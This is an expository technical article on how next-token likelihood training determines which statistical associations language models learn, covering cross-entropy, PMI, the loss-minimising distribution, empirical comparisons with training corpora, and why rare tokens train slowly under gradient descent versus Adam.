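# How likelihood training determines which statistical associations language models learn

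## Background: next-token prediction, likelihood and co-occurrence

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers build one by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, called its parameters, until the network gives high probability to the text in a very large collection, called the corpus. In the process, the network learns associations between things that appear together, meaning that the presence of one item changes the probability the model gives to another. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives some examples: roses and dahlias with "flowers", *A Room of One's Own* with Virginia Woolf, and, less desirably, "professor" with "he". Some associations form early in training and stay, while others form late, fade, or never form. How often a pattern occurs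 in the corpus strongly affects this, but less directly than one might expect, because training fits proportions rather than counts.

### Tokens, contexts and the probability of a text

A token is a piece of text, either a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000. Common English words mostly take one token each. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a 12-word German title.

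A token's context is the tokens that come before it. After the context "So long and thanks for", a model might give a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A set of probabilities like this, which sums to one, is called a next-token distribution. A real model would spread some probability over its whole vocabulary.

Next-token distributions are all one needs to give a probability to an entire text. By the chain rule of probability,

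P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This holds exactly for any text. The simplest models, called n-gram models, approximate it by predicting each token from only the last n − 1 tokens, using counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with n = 2, using queries to an old dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in the queries and "want" comes next 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. For "I want English food", the full product is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. The first factor is the probability that a query opens with "I", and the last is the probability that it ends after "food".

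That 0.33 is one entry in an empirical next-token distribution, which gives the fraction of a context's occurrences in the corpus that are followed by each token. Counting works for one-word contexts but fails for long ones, because people keep writing new sentences and most sentences appear too few times even on the whole web. A neural network gets around this by using the same parameters for every context, so fitting one context affects its predictions for others. Its capacity, the amount of information about the data that it can store, is finite.

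A toy corpus of 1,000 sentences illustrates these quantities. Every sentence has the form "The capital of France is Paris", and each city name is a single token. Of the 900 sentences about France, 891 end in Paris and 9 in Lyon. Of the 100 about Vanuatu, 90 end in Port Vila, its capital, and 10 in Nouméa, the capital of New Caledonia. After "The capital of France is", the empirical next-token distribution assigns probability 0.99 to Paris and 0.01 to Lyon. After "The capital of Vanuatu is", it assigns 0.90 to Port Vila and 0.10 to Nouméa.

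Frequency is how often a pattern occurs, measured either as a count or as a share of the corpus. The Port Vila sentence occurs 90 times and makes up 9% of the corpus, while the conditional probability of Port Vila given its context is 90%. These numbers are easy to confuse. Breadth is the number of different wordings, documents and situations in which a pattern occurs. The toy corpus has almost no breadth because it repeats one wording throughout.

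### Loss, likelihood and entropy

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to its training text. For a corpus of any size that product is far too small for a computer to store, so in practice software adds logarithms. The negative log probability of the token that occurred is that token's surprisal, and the average surprisal over all T tokens of the corpus is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 given its context) + … + log P(token T given its context)]

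Surprisal is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, or in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In "I want English food" the five surprisals are 2.0, 1.6, 9.8, 1.0 and 0.6 bits, which average 3.0. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from "English", which follows about one in 900 occurrences of "want".

The name "cross-entropy" comes from a more general formula that compares two distributions over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin explain that in language modelling, the target distribution has a 1 for the token that came next and a 0 for every other token, so the formula reduces to the negative log probability of the token that came next.

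Minimising the loss maximises the likelihood. The sum in the brackets is the logarithm of the product in the chain rule, so the loss equals −(1/T) × log(likelihood). T is constant for a given corpus, so the loss falls as the likelihood rises. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest loss by gradient descent, which makes many small parameter changes, each in a direction that lowers the loss on a sample of text, but it is not guaranteed to reach them.

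The loss formula does not depend on whether a sentence is true, so the ten Nouméa sentences contribute to the loss by the same rule as the ninety correct ones. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that reason step by step. It argues that likelihood training can transfer whatever information about answers the data contain, but does not by itself ensure that the model's answers are correct.

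Some of the loss is unavoidable. Entropy measures a distribution's uncertainty as the average surprisal of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The choice of city has an entropy of 0.08 bits in the France context and 0.47 bits in the Vanuatu context, and no model can get its average loss on those city tokens below these figures. An overconfident model that put 0.99 on Port Vila and 0.01 on Nouméa would have an average loss of 0.68 bits in the Vanuatu context, which is above the 0.47-bit minimum.

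### Pretraining and post-training

Developers first apply this loss in pretraining, the long initial training run on a large corpus of mostly web text. The corpus for Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model with 405 billion parameters, contained more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. To find out when a model learned something, researchers usually look at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

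Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. It usually starts with instruction tuning, on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it is computed only on the response tokens. Later stages use other objectives. Preference alignment raises the probability of responses that people or other models judged better and lowers that of the rejected ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward when its answer passes a program's check. Strictly speaking, then, only pretraining and instruction tuning are likelihood training, and pretraining uses far more text.

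### Co-occurrence and PMI

Linguists were measuring associations from raw counts long before large neural networks. They start from co-occurrence, the appearance of two items within the same stretch of text. The researcher chooses the stretch, which can be a sentence, a document or, as in *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012), a window of words around a target word. Co-occurrence in this sense ignores order, whereas a next-token probability depends on order because it is the probability of a token at one position given the text before it.

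From co-occurrence counts one can compute a conditional probability, the share of one word's occurrences that come with the other. That figure can be high for a dull reason, namely that the second word is common everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

The denominator is how often x and y would appear together if they were independent. PMI is zero when they are independent and positive when they appear together more often than they would by chance. It is also the log of the factor by which the presence of x multiplies the probability of y. The measure goes back to the information theorist Robert Fano in 1961, and *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) applied it to words.

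Conditional probability and PMI can disagree about which word is most strongly associated with another. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, has a small table of counts from Wikipedia in which "strawberry" occurs 80 times, 60 of them with "pie" and 19 with "sugar". "Pie" has the higher conditional probability given "strawberry", at 0.75 against 0.24, but "sugar" has the higher PMI, at 5.51 bits against 4.10. This is because "pie" occurs 512 times in the table, mostly with "cherry", whereas "sugar" occurs only 61 times, so its 19 co-occurrences with "strawberry" are much further above chance. Both rankings are valid, but "pie" is the better choice for guessing which word accompanies "strawberry".

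In the toy corpus the disagreement is starker:

| Pair | Count | Share of corpus | Probability of the city given the country | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 891 | 89.1% | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| France, Lyon | 9 | 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Vanuatu, Port Vila | 90 | 9.0% | 0.90 | 3.32 |
| Vanuatu, Nouméa | 10 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 3.32 |

PMI puts both Vanuatu pairs far above both French ones. Each city appears with only one country, so PMI depends only on how rare the country is and doesn't distinguish the usual answer from the unusual one. This is an extreme case of a known weakness of PMI, its tendency to give rare items high scores. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) discusses a normalised version that runs from −1, for items that never occur together, to +1, for items that occur only together. This version gives 0.96 for Port Vila, 0.91 for Paris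 and 0.50 for Nouméa, which is more sensible, though Port Vila still scores higher than Paris.

The likelihood objective fits next-token probabilities, shown in the fourth column of the table, so a high PMI in the corpus does not imply a high probability in a language model. By contrast, *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (Kenyon-Dean, 2019) showed that some older methods for representing words as vectors fit something close to PMI.

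### Four senses of "learned most strongly"

The claim that a model has learned one association more strongly than another can mean that it gives the associated token a higher probability at the end of training, or that it learned the association earlier. It can also mean that the association is more resistant to forgetting, so the token's probability stays high as training continues on other text, or that the association overrides the prompt (the text a user supplies as context) when the prompt states something else.

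Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, measured probability, timing and forgetting separately. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model five times from different random starting points, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and tracked the surprisal of one million tokens in held-out passages. For probability, they averaged surprisal over the last quarter of training. For timing, they used "age of acquisition", a term from child research that can mark the age at which half of children produce a word. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already adapted the term to language models. They counted a token as acquired when its smoothed surprisal curve first got halfway from random guessing to its lowest point. For forgetting, they measured "forgettability", the sum of all the later rises in that curve.

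The measures are only loosely related. Final surprisal has a correlation of 0.62 with forgettability and 0.31 with age of acquisition. Age of acquisition and forgettability have a correlation of 0.14, so when a model learns a token barely predicts whether it will later forget it. The definition of age of acquisition probably explains some of this. With a vocabulary of 50,000, random guessing gives a surprisal of 15.6 bits. A token whose surprisal never falls below 9 bits counts as acquired at 12.3 bits, a probability of roughly one in 5,000. A model can therefore "acquire" a token early and still predict it badly. The models were small by current standards and most of the tokens were ordinary words, so the exact correlations may not carry over to facts in large models.

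To test whether an association overrides the prompt, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the country's capital. Across 62,992 inputs to Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, the model gave the memorised answer (Warsaw, in this example) more often for countries with more frequent names. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and found a clear effect of this kind in 17. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, the correlation between name frequency and memorised answers was about zero.

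The paper offers two explanations. The Qwen3 models reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, and that may be enough to learn even rarely mentioned countries well, in which case the frequency effect is a sign of incomplete learning. Or the frequency estimates may be inaccurate, since they came from a general word list and not from Qwen3's own training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

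Overriding is also the least stable of the four senses. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question moved the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Post-training also shifted the rate, but not in a consistent direction. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it fell by about 13 points in Qwen3 and rose by about 21 in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. A low rate can also occur because a model cannot recall the fact at all. The smaller Pythia models almost never named a book's correct author when the prompt gave a false one, but they could not name the author without the false sentence either.

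## The distribution that minimises the loss

If a model could set the next-token distribution for each context freely and separately, it would reach the lowest possible loss by copying the empirical next-token distribution of its corpus. This distribution is a reference point for real models, whose predictions depart from it in measurable ways.

### Entropy plus divergence

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, rewrites the loss by grouping together all occurrences of the same context. Let π(c) be the share of the corpus's predictions that have context c. Let p(t given c) be the fraction of those in which token t comes next, and q(t given c) the model's probability for t. Then

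loss = −Σ_c π(c) Σ_t p(t given c) × log q(t given c)

Only shares appear here, so repeating every document in the corpus twice would leave the loss of any given model unchanged. Adding and subtracting log p(t given c) splits the loss into two parts:

loss = Σ_c π(c) × H(p_c) + Σ_c π(c) × KL(p_c ‖ q_c)

H(p_c) is the entropy of the empirical distribution after context c. The other quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model:

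KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) × log [p(t) / q(t)]

The KL part of the loss is the average extra surprisal from predicting with q when the tokens follow p. The entropy part depends only on the corpus, so training can reduce only the KL part.

KL is never negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Setting x = q(t)/p(t) and summing over the tokens that do occur after the context gives

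−KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × ln [q(t)/p(t)] ≤ Σ [q(t) − p(t)] = Σ q(t) − 1 ≤ 0

KL is therefore zero only if q equals p for every token that occurs, which leaves no probability for any other token. The loss reaches its minimum when this holds in every context. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) gives the same result for whole sequences, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses the chain rule to connect the token and sequence results.

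A real network can only approach this minimum. Its last step, the softmax, exponentiates a score for each token and divides each result by their sum, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Thrampoulidis works out the conditions under which the loss can still come arbitrarily close to the entropy as the parameters grow.

Matching the true proportions minimises the loss because the loss uses the logarithm of the probability. Suppose training instead rewarded a model with the plain probability it gave to the token that came next. If Port Vila follows "The capital of Vanuatu is" 90% of the time, the model would then do best by giving Port Vila 100%. According to Aboulalaâ, the logarithmic loss is essentially the only rule that depends solely on the probability of the token that occurred and is optimised by the true proportions.

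### The toy corpus at its optimum

In the toy corpus of 900 sentences about France and 100 about Vanuatu, copying gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.47, or about 0.12 bits per city. A model that cannot use the country has to give the same distribution after every sentence opening. By the argument above, its loss is lowest when that distribution matches the overall share of each city: 0.891 for Paris, 0.09 for Port Vila, 0.01 for Nouméa and 0.009 for Lyon. The loss is then about 0.59 bits per city, and sampling from the model for the capital of Vanuatu produces "Paris" 89% of the time.

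The difference of 0.47 bits is the KL part of the loss. It comes to 0.15 bits for each French sentence and 3.32 bits for each sentence about Vanuatu, which are the PMI values from the earlier table. They match because the blind model leaves out the factor whose log is the PMI. The gain from learning to use the country is the PMI averaged over all sentences. Sentences about Vanuatu account for 71% of this gain, though they are a tenth of the total.

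If the corpus had 100 times as many French sentences, Vanuatu's share of it would fall from 10% to 0.11%, but the best distribution after "The capital of Vanuatu is" would still be 0.90 for Port Vila and 0.10 for Nouméa. A context's optimal distribution depends on how often each continuation follows it, not on how often the context itself appears. Ten more sentences that continue this context with Nouméa would therefore change the proportions. The extra French text would make errors on Vanuatu add less to the average loss, and the blind model's excess loss would fall from 0.47 bits to about 0.012. Unlimited training would remove even that excess, but in limited training a context's share of the corpus affects how strongly the gradient corrects errors on it.

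### Truth, cause and harm

The loss does not depend on whether the sentences are true, so if Port Vila and Nouméa were swapped in all 100 sentences about Vanuatu, the minimum would still be 0.12 bits, and the best model would give Nouméa a probability of 0.90. Aboulalaâ points out that a high probability indicates agreement with the corpus, not with reality.

The best model also reproduces associations that are not causal. If "storm" often follows a mention of a falling barometer, the best model predicts "storm" after such a mention, although barometers do not cause storms. It reproduces harmful associations too. Thrampoulidis uses the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" and "mother" might follow at different rates. The best model matches those rates whether they reflect actual employment or the writers' prejudices.

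Trained models might still favour true statements, for instance if truths were easier to fit. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on a corpus of 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that copied the corpus proportions would score 50%.

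When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When they followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length. Smaller models scored below 50% in both conditions, partly because they assigned probability to solutions that never occurred. On a related corpus, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored 54% to 57% with random errors and close to 50% with a consistent rule.

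Predictability seems to explain the difference better than truth does. When a single visible digit in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared, a pattern that the larger models could learn, the correct share fell to about 43% to 45%. A false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication left the correct share at 55.6%, which does not fit this account, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation. Proportions could also outweigh the other factors. When solutions that followed a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones four to one, the models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. These are small models on synthetic maths, but the results give little reason to expect likelihood training to filter out a consistent falsehood.

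### Why near-zero probabilities cost so much

KL divergence is not symmetric. The loss uses KL(p ‖ q), with the data distribution first, which weights each token's log ratio by p(t). If a token occurs in the corpus, its term grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. A token that never occurs adds no term, so giving it probability raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less for the other tokens.

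Two faulty models of the Vanuatu context illustrate the asymmetry. The first gives Nouméa a probability of one in a million and Port Vila the rest, which raises the loss 1.52 bits above the minimum. The second gives 10% of its probability to gibberish and divides the remainder between the two cities in the right proportion, which raises the loss by only 0.15 bits. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), ranks them the other way, at 0.15 bits for the first model and infinity for the second.

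Statisticians call the order used in training "mass-covering" because it pushes a model to give probability to everything in the data, even if the model also gives probability to other things. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves one benefit of this. If the family of models contains the true distribution, maximum likelihood can ensure that a model rarely gives a response far less probability than it has in the data, even when the cross-entropy is still very large.

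The drawback is that rare bad examples also influence the model. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) found that a few invalid or noisy examples could change a model's behaviour considerably and make its text less faithful. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a sample of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Deployed systems usually exclude the least probable tokens before sampling for this reason.

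### How closely trained models match their corpus

Some common checks, such as calibration, are too weak to show that a model is near the optimum. A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why likelihood training favours calibration. If a model gave too much total probability to the outputs it ranks as likely, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the loss, so a model at a minimum cannot have that bias. They reprint OpenAI results in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

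Another check compares a model's average loss with the average entropy of its predictions, since the two are equal at the optimum. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, found only a small gap in base models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, but they warn that this comparison is not a test of calibration. The blind model in the toy corpus would pass both checks, because it gives Paris a probability of 89.1%, Paris comes next 89.1% of the time, and its loss and predicted entropy are both 0.59 bits.

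Izzo (2026) made the stricter comparison, one context at a time, in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. Izzo used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and counted continuations in the Pile, their public training corpus. Izzo measured disagreement by total variation distance (TV), half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each token. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

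Most sequences of 20 or more tokens occur only once, even in a corpus of this size, so a simple random sample would have been nearly useless. Izzo instead sorted contexts into bins by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by count, from one occurrence to more than a million, and sampled from each bin to get 83,963 contexts. Percentages from this study therefore describe a sample in which frequent contexts are far more common than in ordinary text.

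For 20% of the sample, the match was almost perfect, with a TV of at most 0.0056. The match generally improved with model size and with training. Among the tenth of contexts that the 12-billion-parameter model matched best, half occurred more than 22,000 times, and nearly all had just one likely continuation. Many were templates, code or markup. One markup fragment ending in "supplementary-" occurs 6.4 million times and almost always continues the same way.

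The worst-matched tenth of contexts had a median count of two, and the models did not overfit them. For example, "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, so the empirical distribution puts all its probability on the one token that followed. Pythia-12B spread its probability about as widely as a uniform choice among 470 tokens, and the total variation distance between the two distributions was 1.00.

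More surprisingly, the models also did badly on some very frequent contexts. For Pythia-12B, among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the TV had a Spearman (rank) correlation of +0.81 with the entropy of the empirical distribution, so the match tended to be worse when the continuation was more uncertain. For example, one fragment of Java code ending in "private String" occurs 14,151 times, always before a variable name. The names are about as varied as a uniform choice among 310 tokens, but the model's distribution was as broad as a uniform choice among 1,000, and the TV was 0.79. Noise in the counts can't explain much of this. With 14,151 independent draws from 310 equally likely tokens, chance would produce a TV of about 0.06, though an uneven distribution or copied files would raise that somewhat.

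Models did better on longer contexts. Among frequent, high-entropy contexts, length had a correlation of −0.70 with TV. Izzo suggests that a longer input lets a transformer, the standard network design for language models, express more kinds of distribution. Another likely reason is that training contains few predictions from short contexts alone. Each Pythia training sequence has 2,048 predictions, and only one of them uses exactly four tokens of context. In the middle of a document, the same four tokens follow earlier text that also helps determine the next token. Izzo similarly notes that the smallest contexts contribute little to the overall loss.

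### Possible causes of the mismatch

Izzo also compared the models with a narrower target, which might explain part of the mismatch. Training cut the Pile into blocks and predicted each token from everything since the start of its block, so a short context is the full context only when it opens a block. The models matched counts from block openings less closely than counts from all positions. The block-opening counts are noisier, because they use about one occurrence in 2,049. But position itself also made almost no difference, as shifting the starting points by 1 or 1,024 tokens gave nearly identical results. To check the method, Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on only two batches of text, and it did show the expected preference for block openings.

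The softmax bottleneck is another possible explanation for the mismatch. A model summarises each context in a fixed number of internal values, 2,560 in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and calculates the scores of some 50,000 tokens from them. The table of scores for all contexts therefore has a rank of at most 2,560, so every row is a combination of 2,560 basic patterns. If real text needed more patterns than that, no choice of parameters could fit it. Izzo fitted a table of this rank directly to the sampled distributions, with no other restrictions, and the table matched them far better than any trained model did. The bottleneck therefore does not explain the mismatch on these contexts, though it may still matter across the whole corpus, because the sample is tiny compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions made in training.

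The same layer may instead make good solutions hard to find. In training, corrections to the token scores have to pass back through it to reach the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, found that the layer removes 95% to 99% of the gradient's size in several model families, including Pythia. They also invented a trivial language in which every text repeats a single token. Parameters that predict it almost perfectly exist for any vocabulary size, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a model with 106 million parameters failed to learn it properly at any step size they tried. This could explain why the Pythia models fall short of the low-rank fit, although nobody has tested that link directly.

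To measure the effect of chance, Izzo compared models of the same design that had different random starting points and data orders. At 70 million parameters, two such models differed more from each other, on average, than from the corpus. At the two larger sizes tested, they differed more from the corpus than from each other, so most of their mismatch with the corpus is systematic. This comparison doesn't establish whether models with different designs depart from the corpus in the same way. Comparisons involving the largest Pythia models need some caution, because the developers set the starting parameters of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter versions incorrectly.

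### Smoothing and generalisation

For rare contexts, a poor match to the training data is often desirable. A sentence that occurs once records only one of the many choices its writer could have made. Matching it exactly would lower the training loss but worsen predictions on new text. In the extreme case, as Aboulalaâ points out, the empirical distribution over whole texts gives every new text a probability of zero.

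Designers of n-gram models dealt with this by smoothing, which moves some probability to continuations that never occurred, and by back-off, which uses counts for a shorter context when the full one is too rare. Neural networks do something similar without an explicit rule, because their contexts share parameters. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on synthetic children's stories and examined contexts of seven tokens. The more often a context occurred, the closer the model's predictions were to the distribution of tokens that followed it in the training data. For many other contexts, counts based on only the last few tokens described the predictions better.

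Sharing helps only when contexts have something in common. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers did worse than counting methods when each context had arbitrary next-token probabilities. By contrast, Izzo found rare contexts, such as program error listings, where the only recorded continuation got a fair amount of probability because similar text made it predictable.

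Facts such as birthdays are only partly predictable from other text. A model can learn from other biographies that a date should follow "was born on", but not which date. Kalai and colleagues note that a model trained on an error-free corpus would make no errors if it only repeated documents, but will produce some false statements if it generalises. The smoothing that lets a model produce new sentences also gives some probability to plausible wrong dates.

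None of this justifies the poor match on frequent contexts with many continuations. After 14,151 occurrences, the counts already estimate the proportions well, so spreading the probability much more widely worsens predictions on new text from the same source as well as on the training text.

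## How frequency sets the strength of the training signal

The best distribution for a context depends only on the proportions of its continuations, but training approaches that distribution in many small steps whose size depends on how often the context occurs.

### Predicted minus observed

A logit is the score that a network gives a token before the softmax. If z(t) is the logit of token t in context c, then

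log q(t given c) = z(t) − log Σ_j exp z(j)

Raising the logit of one token, k, by a tiny amount raises the first term by that amount if t is k, and otherwise leaves it alone. It raises the second term by the same amount times q(k given c). Averaging over the tokens that follow the context, and using natural logarithms, gives the gradient of the loss:

∂loss/∂z(k) = π(c) × [q(k given c) − p(k given c)]

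The term in brackets is the predicted probability minus the observed one, and π(c) is the context's share of the corpus. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the update to a logit is proportional to π(c) times the difference between the observed and predicted probabilities (observed minus predicted). A rare context therefore produces a small update even when the model's error there is large.

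In the toy corpus, suppose the model has separate logits for each country, considers only the four cities, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.25. The first pulls are then:

| City | Pull after "The capital of France is" | Pull after "The capital of Vanuatu is" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.25) = +0.67 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.025 |
| Lyon | 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.25) = −0.22 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.025 |
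| Port Vila | 0.9 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.225 | 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.25) = +0.065 |
| Nouméa | 0.9 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.225 | 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.25) = −0.015 |

The pull towards Paris is about ten times the pull towards Port Vila. The errors are similar, at 0.74 and 0.65, so nearly all of the difference comes from the countries' shares of the corpus. With a step size of 1, ten steps of gradient descent raise the probability of Paris to 91% but that of Port Vila to only 42%. By then the pull towards Paris has fallen to 0.08, because little error remains. If the corpus had 100 times as many French sentences, the first pull towards Port Vila would be 0.0007.

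Real networks share parameters between contexts, so the pulls from different contexts combine on each parameter. A model that does not yet use the country has one logit per city, and the pull on that logit is the sum of the city's row. For Port Vila this is 0.065 − 0.225 = −0.16, so training begins by making Port Vila less likely everywhere, including after "Vanuatu". This matters for real language models because they tend to fit overall token frequencies before longer contexts.

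### Zipf's law and slow progress on rare tokens

Token frequencies are far more uneven in natural text than in the toy corpus. According to Zipf's law, the k-th most frequent word makes up a share of the text proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens that followed this law exactly, the most common token would make up 10% of the text and the rarest 0.001%. The top 75 tokens would make up half of it. Real text roughly follows this pattern. *MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 135 distinct tokens cover half of the Brown Corpus, which has over a million tokens.

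If one of two classes made up only 1% of the data, learning it slowly would barely affect the average loss. But under Zipf's law, rare tokens together make up so much of the data that slow progress on them slows training as a whole. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues proposed this as a reason why plain gradient descent does badly on text in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024).

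The simplest model with this problem is the softmax unigram model, which ignores context and has one logit per token. The gradient for each logit is the token's predicted probability minus its observed probability. With 10,000 tokens and a uniform start, every token has a predicted probability of 0.01%. The negative gradient, which sets the direction of the update, starts at 0.10 for the most common token and −0.00009 for the rarest, over a thousand times smaller in magnitude. As the common tokens' logits rise, the rare tokens all lose probability together, but the differences among the rare tokens depend on their own small gradients.

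A larger step size does not solve this, because the most frequent tokens make training unstable if the step is too large. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified loss in which each step multiplies a token's error by 1 − απ, where α is the step size and π is the token's share. If the top token has a share of 10%, a step size of 10 removes its error in one step. At that step size, a token with a share of 0.001% needs about 6,900 steps to halve its error.

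Sign descent avoids the problem by using only the sign of each gradient and moving every parameter by the same amount. In the toy corpus with separate logits, five such steps of 0.2 bring both Paris and Port Vila to 71%. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, works in a similar way. It divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed.

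Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups that each covered about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of text at each step, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while the optimizer Adam made progress on all of them. They then produced the same failure with images by adding about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a standard set of ten handwritten digits, which had about 5,000 images per digit. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, even though it used the whole dataset at every step. Random sampling therefore did not cause this failure.

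Yadav, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, turned this into a theorem about the unigram model. For a vocabulary of d tokens that follows Zipf's law, they proved that after T steps of a suitable size, sign descent is within

(log d)² × log T / (4T)

of the lowest possible loss. They also proved a lower bound for gradient descent. If its step size does not depend on d, the number of steps it needs to reach a fixed small error grows almost in proportion to d. For sign descent, the number grows only with about the square of log d. The proof compares tokens whose true frequencies differ by a factor of two, and shows that gradient descent takes very long to separate such pairs when both are rare. A theoretical explanation of Adam's own advantage in this model is still missing.

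### How far frequency explains Adam's advantage

Uneven token frequencies are not the only reason Adam outperforms SGD. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the human genome with a vocabulary of only five tokens, whose frequencies were nearly equal. SGD still finished with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. When they repeated one of the 2024 image experiments with a newer network design and a cap on gradient size, Adam's advantage shrank by 93%, even though the classes were as uneven as before.

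Their results still give some support to the frequency explanation. In a 50-million-parameter language model, using Adam for only the output layer and SGD everywhere else closed 69% of the gap. The argument about rare tokens applies most directly to the output layer, which calculates the logits.

As batches grew, the advantage shifted from SGD to Adam in most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD lagged behind Adam most on rare tokens when batches were large, but that this gap disappeared with small batches, even though their tokens were just as unevenly distributed.

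The logit gradient suggests why sign-based methods do worse with small batches. Most small batches don't contain a given rare token. Each batch without the token pushes its logit down slightly, and each batch with it pushes the logit up a lot. SGD adds these pushes, and they balance when the predicted probability matches the token's frequency. Sign descent makes every push the same size, so the many pushes down outweigh the few pushes up. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments with a 10,000-token vocabulary, sign descent did worse than SGD with batches of 64 and 1,024 tokens, and better only with batches of 32,768.

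According to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026), Adam has a milder form of the same fault. Its running average of gradient size is highest just after a rare token appears, which shrinks the update that raises the token's probability. The average then decays, so the later updates that lower the probability are shrunk less. The probability therefore settles below the token's true frequency. A smaller step size does not help because it shrinks both kinds of update equally.

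Kar calculated the error exactly for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, assuming that the token arrives at regular intervals. For long gaps between appearances, the token's probability settles at κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times its true frequency, where κ is the gap divided by the length of the optimiser's memory, both measured in steps. The probability is 77% of the true frequency when the gap equals the memory, 22% when it is five times as long, and 3% when it is ten times as long. When tokens arrived at random, as they do in real text, the error for rare tokens was larger.

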